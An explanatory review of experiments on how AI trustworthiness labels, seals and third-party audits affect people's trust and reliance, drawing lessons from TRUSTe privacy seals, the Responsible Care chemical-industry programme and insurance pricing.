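People who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less. This lower trust is justified only if unlabelled systems are worse. Participants learned that the second system had not received a label, but not why. In a real market, the vendor might have failed the audit or been too small to afford one.

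*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in AI systems, though trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants wanted verification most, but they had the most trouble understanding seals for verified systems.

*The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) tested the effect of wording. In the experiment, 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI" and then judged driver-assistance systems. People who read about "trustworthy" AI rated it as easier to use and more benevolent, but the other measures showed no significant difference. Neither group saw an audit result or a seal, so the experiment cannot show whether audits raise trust.

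### Trust and investment

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, compared what people said with what they did in a hypothetical investment decision. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it a financial adviser should invest. Some got an AI adviser and were told nothing about its quality. Others got one certified by TÜV, a German testing organisation known for car inspections, or one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. The rest got a certified human adviser.

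| | AI, no assurance | AI, certified | AI, proven | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor investment differed significantly between the three AI advisers. Tausch and colleagues see a hint of an effect on behaviour in the €15,000 gap between median investments, but this is weak evidence. People favoured round numbers, so a few different answers can shift the median sharply. The averages differ by about €4,300. Because the amounts varied widely, the data are consistent with anything from about €3,000 less to €12,000 more invested with the proven adviser.

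The researchers then told half of the participants that their investment had gained 10% a year, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher among those told of a gain, a very large difference, even though the researchers had explained that market conditions were partly responsible. The participants judged the adviser by returns that were much better evidence about the market than about the adviser.

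### Why the results differ

Unfamiliar labels explain some of the null results. A seal requires people to trust its issuer instead of the system, so it helps only if they know and respect the issuer. In *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures*, an experiment with 180 people on AI job interviews, applicants' views of fairness depended heavily on whether they trusted the certification label. The university students in *Verified, not generated* (2026) trusted AI study materials with a "verified" label because the person who had checked them was someone they knew from their tutorials. In *Why So Skeptical?*, an experiment with 757 people, consumers who were sceptical of a website's seal even became more mistrustful of the company displaying it.

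But unfamiliarity does not explain the result for the certified robo-adviser, because TÜV is a household name in Germany. The wording may matter more. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI, while Tausch and colleagues warned participants that certification did not ensure the adviser worked correctly. If stating an audit's limits removes most of its effect on trust, part of the effect in other studies may come from people assuming the label guarantees more than it does.

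Evidence that low stakes weaken the effect is mixed. Scharowski and colleagues found larger increases for high-stakes uses, whereas de Almeida and colleagues found no significant difference. Wischnewski and colleagues offer another explanation, that a label helps only when people don't already trust the system enough.

All of these experiments used hypothetical choices, so this cannot explain why some found an effect and others did not. It does make them a poor guide to real purchases, because a participant who says a label would make them more willing to accept an AI's loan decision risks nothing by being wrong.

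### Do people trust the better systems?

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people invented smart fridges and voice assistants with red, yellow or green trustworthiness labels. People trusted products with better labels more, were more inclined to use them and said they would pay more for them. But Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random, so the result would have been the same if every label had been false. The study shows that people will follow a label, but whether their trust is calibrated depends on the auditor who awards it.

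Participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow one. If labels are voluntary, a vendor that expects a red label therefore does better with no label. This would not work if buyers were suspicious enough of a missing label, but the participants were not, and neither were those in Jin and colleagues' disclosure game.

Experience with an AI system can correct the trust created by a misleading certificate. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, describes an experiment in which 644 people used AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, people trusted a certified system slightly more than an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant. After using it, they judged it mainly by how reliable it had been, and a certified system that performed badly disappointed them more. People need prompt feedback to correct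 their trust this way, and employers rarely get it about the applicants a hiring tool rejects.

The best evidence on whether people trust the right systems comes from *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that used a small version of Akerlof's market for lemons. Participants earned money for correctly judging whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. In each of 30 rounds, they could answer for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Three, six or nine of the ten were bad, depending on the group.

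Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy score. All good systems had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones. The score therefore improved a buyer's odds without removing the risk:

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a random system is good | Chance that a high-scoring system is good |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 88% |
| 6 | 40% | 67% |
| 9 | 10% | 25% |

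When people could see the scores, they avoided bad systems much more often. They made better decisions when three or six systems were bad, and the benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. But they did not hand over more decisions in total, so measuring only how often people used AI would have shown no effect from the scores.

In the market with nine bad systems and one good one, even a high-scoring system was probably bad. Erlei and colleagues gave one group full information, so its members could identify the good system. They avoided the bad ones but handed over only about 58% of decisions, although the good system was right 90% of the time. On average, they earned about 20% less than they would have by always using the good system. People can therefore learn which system is better and still use it too little.

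The experiment tested disclosure rather than audits, since participants had no reason to doubt the scores. It shows that people can make better choices when they have an honest, simple measure of quality, which a seal with lax entry rules may not provide.

### Who seeks a seal? The case of TRUSTe

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) compared websites with and without the seal, using data from SiteAdvisor, which ran automated tests for spam, spyware and similar problems. About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the uncertified ones, so seeing the seal should have made a visitor slightly less confident in a site. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites.

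Dishonest sites had more reason to want the TRUSTe seal, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. The seal did not make these sites worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a seal costs $1,000 a year. A famous shop gains only $500 from it because customers already trust the name, an honest newcomer gains $3,000, and a site that plans to abuse its visitors' data gains $5,000. If every applicant gets the seal, the newcomer and the dishonest site both buy it, and the famous shop does not.

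Now suppose the certifier checks applicants carefully and passes 95% of honest sites but only 10% of dishonest ones. Applying is then worth $2,850 on average to the newcomer and $500 to the dishonest site, so only the newcomer applies. Strict entry requirements thus work partly by discouraging dishonest sites from applying. Edelman's finding that members of BBBOnLine, a rival seal with tougher entry requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than other sites supports this.

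TRUSTe's seal covered privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor also tested for other kinds of harm. A site could follow its published privacy policy and still send spam. This difference is a fair defence of TRUSTe's honesty, but visitors may not have understood it. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study of WebTrust, another online seal, in which consumers took assurance about a company's business and security practices as a sign that its products were good. An AI vendor with a certificate for its management system could benefit from the same mistake.

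Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for AI seals. If certified systems did no better than uncertified ones in independent tests, the increases in trust that Scharowski et al. and de Almeida et al. measured would be harmful, because people would rely more on systems that did not deserve it.

### Who improves after joining? Responsible Care

A seal can also fail after a firm obtains it. The US chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of good practice on safety and pollution. In its early years, the programme did not require outside audits and had no explicit penalties for members that broke the codes.

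Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tracked toxic emissions from US chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

As with TRUSTe, the companies with the worst records had the most to gain from a better reputation. But selection alone does not easily explain the slow improvement, since a dirty plant usually has more cheap ways to cut pollution than a clean one. Moral hazard could explain it, because every member could benefit from the programme's good name while leaving the expensive work to the others. Joining may also have relieved public pressure that would otherwise have forced a company to act.

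King and Lenox could not assign membership at random, so members may have differed from other companies in ways that slowed their progress. Their study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it made companies worse. Companies also joined the association for other reasons, such as lobbying, so membership is a less deliberate signal than buying a seal.

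Strict entry requirements would have excluded the dirtiest companies or made them clean up first, but they would not have stopped members from reducing their efforts later. Preventing this takes repeated checks and a believable threat of expulsion.

The certifier also has to carry out the checks it promises. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of failing to conduct yearly checks of certified companies in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013, while telling the public that it did. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. *Verified, not generated* describes a similar risk with AI study materials, where a label can stay in place after the checking has become cursory. It recommends recording what was checked, who checked it and when. Buyers could use such a record to spot an out-of-date seal, but they would need another way to tell whether the check was thorough.

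The chemical association later required members to get outside certification of their management systems. Certification made the codes harder to ignore completely but, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for AI, it set no limit on the harm a company could cause.

### Buyers, insurers and investors

Professional buyers have more money at stake than survey participants and can pay experts to read audit reports. No published study appears to have measured whether third-party audits of AI systems change the contracts these buyers sign, the premiums insurers charge or the prices investors pay for shares. The case that audits discipline AI firms through the market still rests on theory and evidence from other industries.

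In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 interviewees, most of them in technical jobs, labels that summarised an AI model's accuracy and use of resources. The interviewees liked the labels' simplicity, and their trust depended most on how usable the label was and how credible they found the body behind it. They disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves or use a third party. These are the opinions of a small group of volunteers, none of whom was buying a labelled product.

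In other markets, credible information has changed what people buy. Erlei and colleagues cite studies in which prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. They also cite evidence that public report cards in health care affected patients' choices but led to risk selection, where providers avoid patients who might worsen their results. An AI vendor could similarly improve its audited figures by refusing difficult customers.

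A contract that requires an audit would be only weak evidence of calibrated trust. A purchasing manager may ask for a certificate mainly to avoid blame if something goes wrong, and may accept one from any auditor. Stronger evidence would be buyers paying more for a pass from a strict auditor than from a lenient one, or demanding a discount when the auditor reported problems.

Insurers would provide a better test because they lose money when they trust the wrong systems. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 1% of unaudited hiring tools lead to a $2 million claim each year, but only 0.6% of audited ones do. Expected claims would then cost $20,000 for an unaudited tool and $12,000 for an audited one, so an insurer could offer a discount of up to $8,000. If the audit cost $20,000, the discount alone would not persuade a vendor to pay for it.

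A discount based on real claims would show that the audit carried useful information, even if it hadn't improved any systems. Careful vendors might simply be more willing to be audited, the reverse of what happened with TRUSTe. An insurer can set a premium without knowing whether the audit made vendors careful or only identified those that already were, but a regulator deciding whether to make audits compulsory needs to know, because a compulsory audit no longer shows which vendors were willing to have one.
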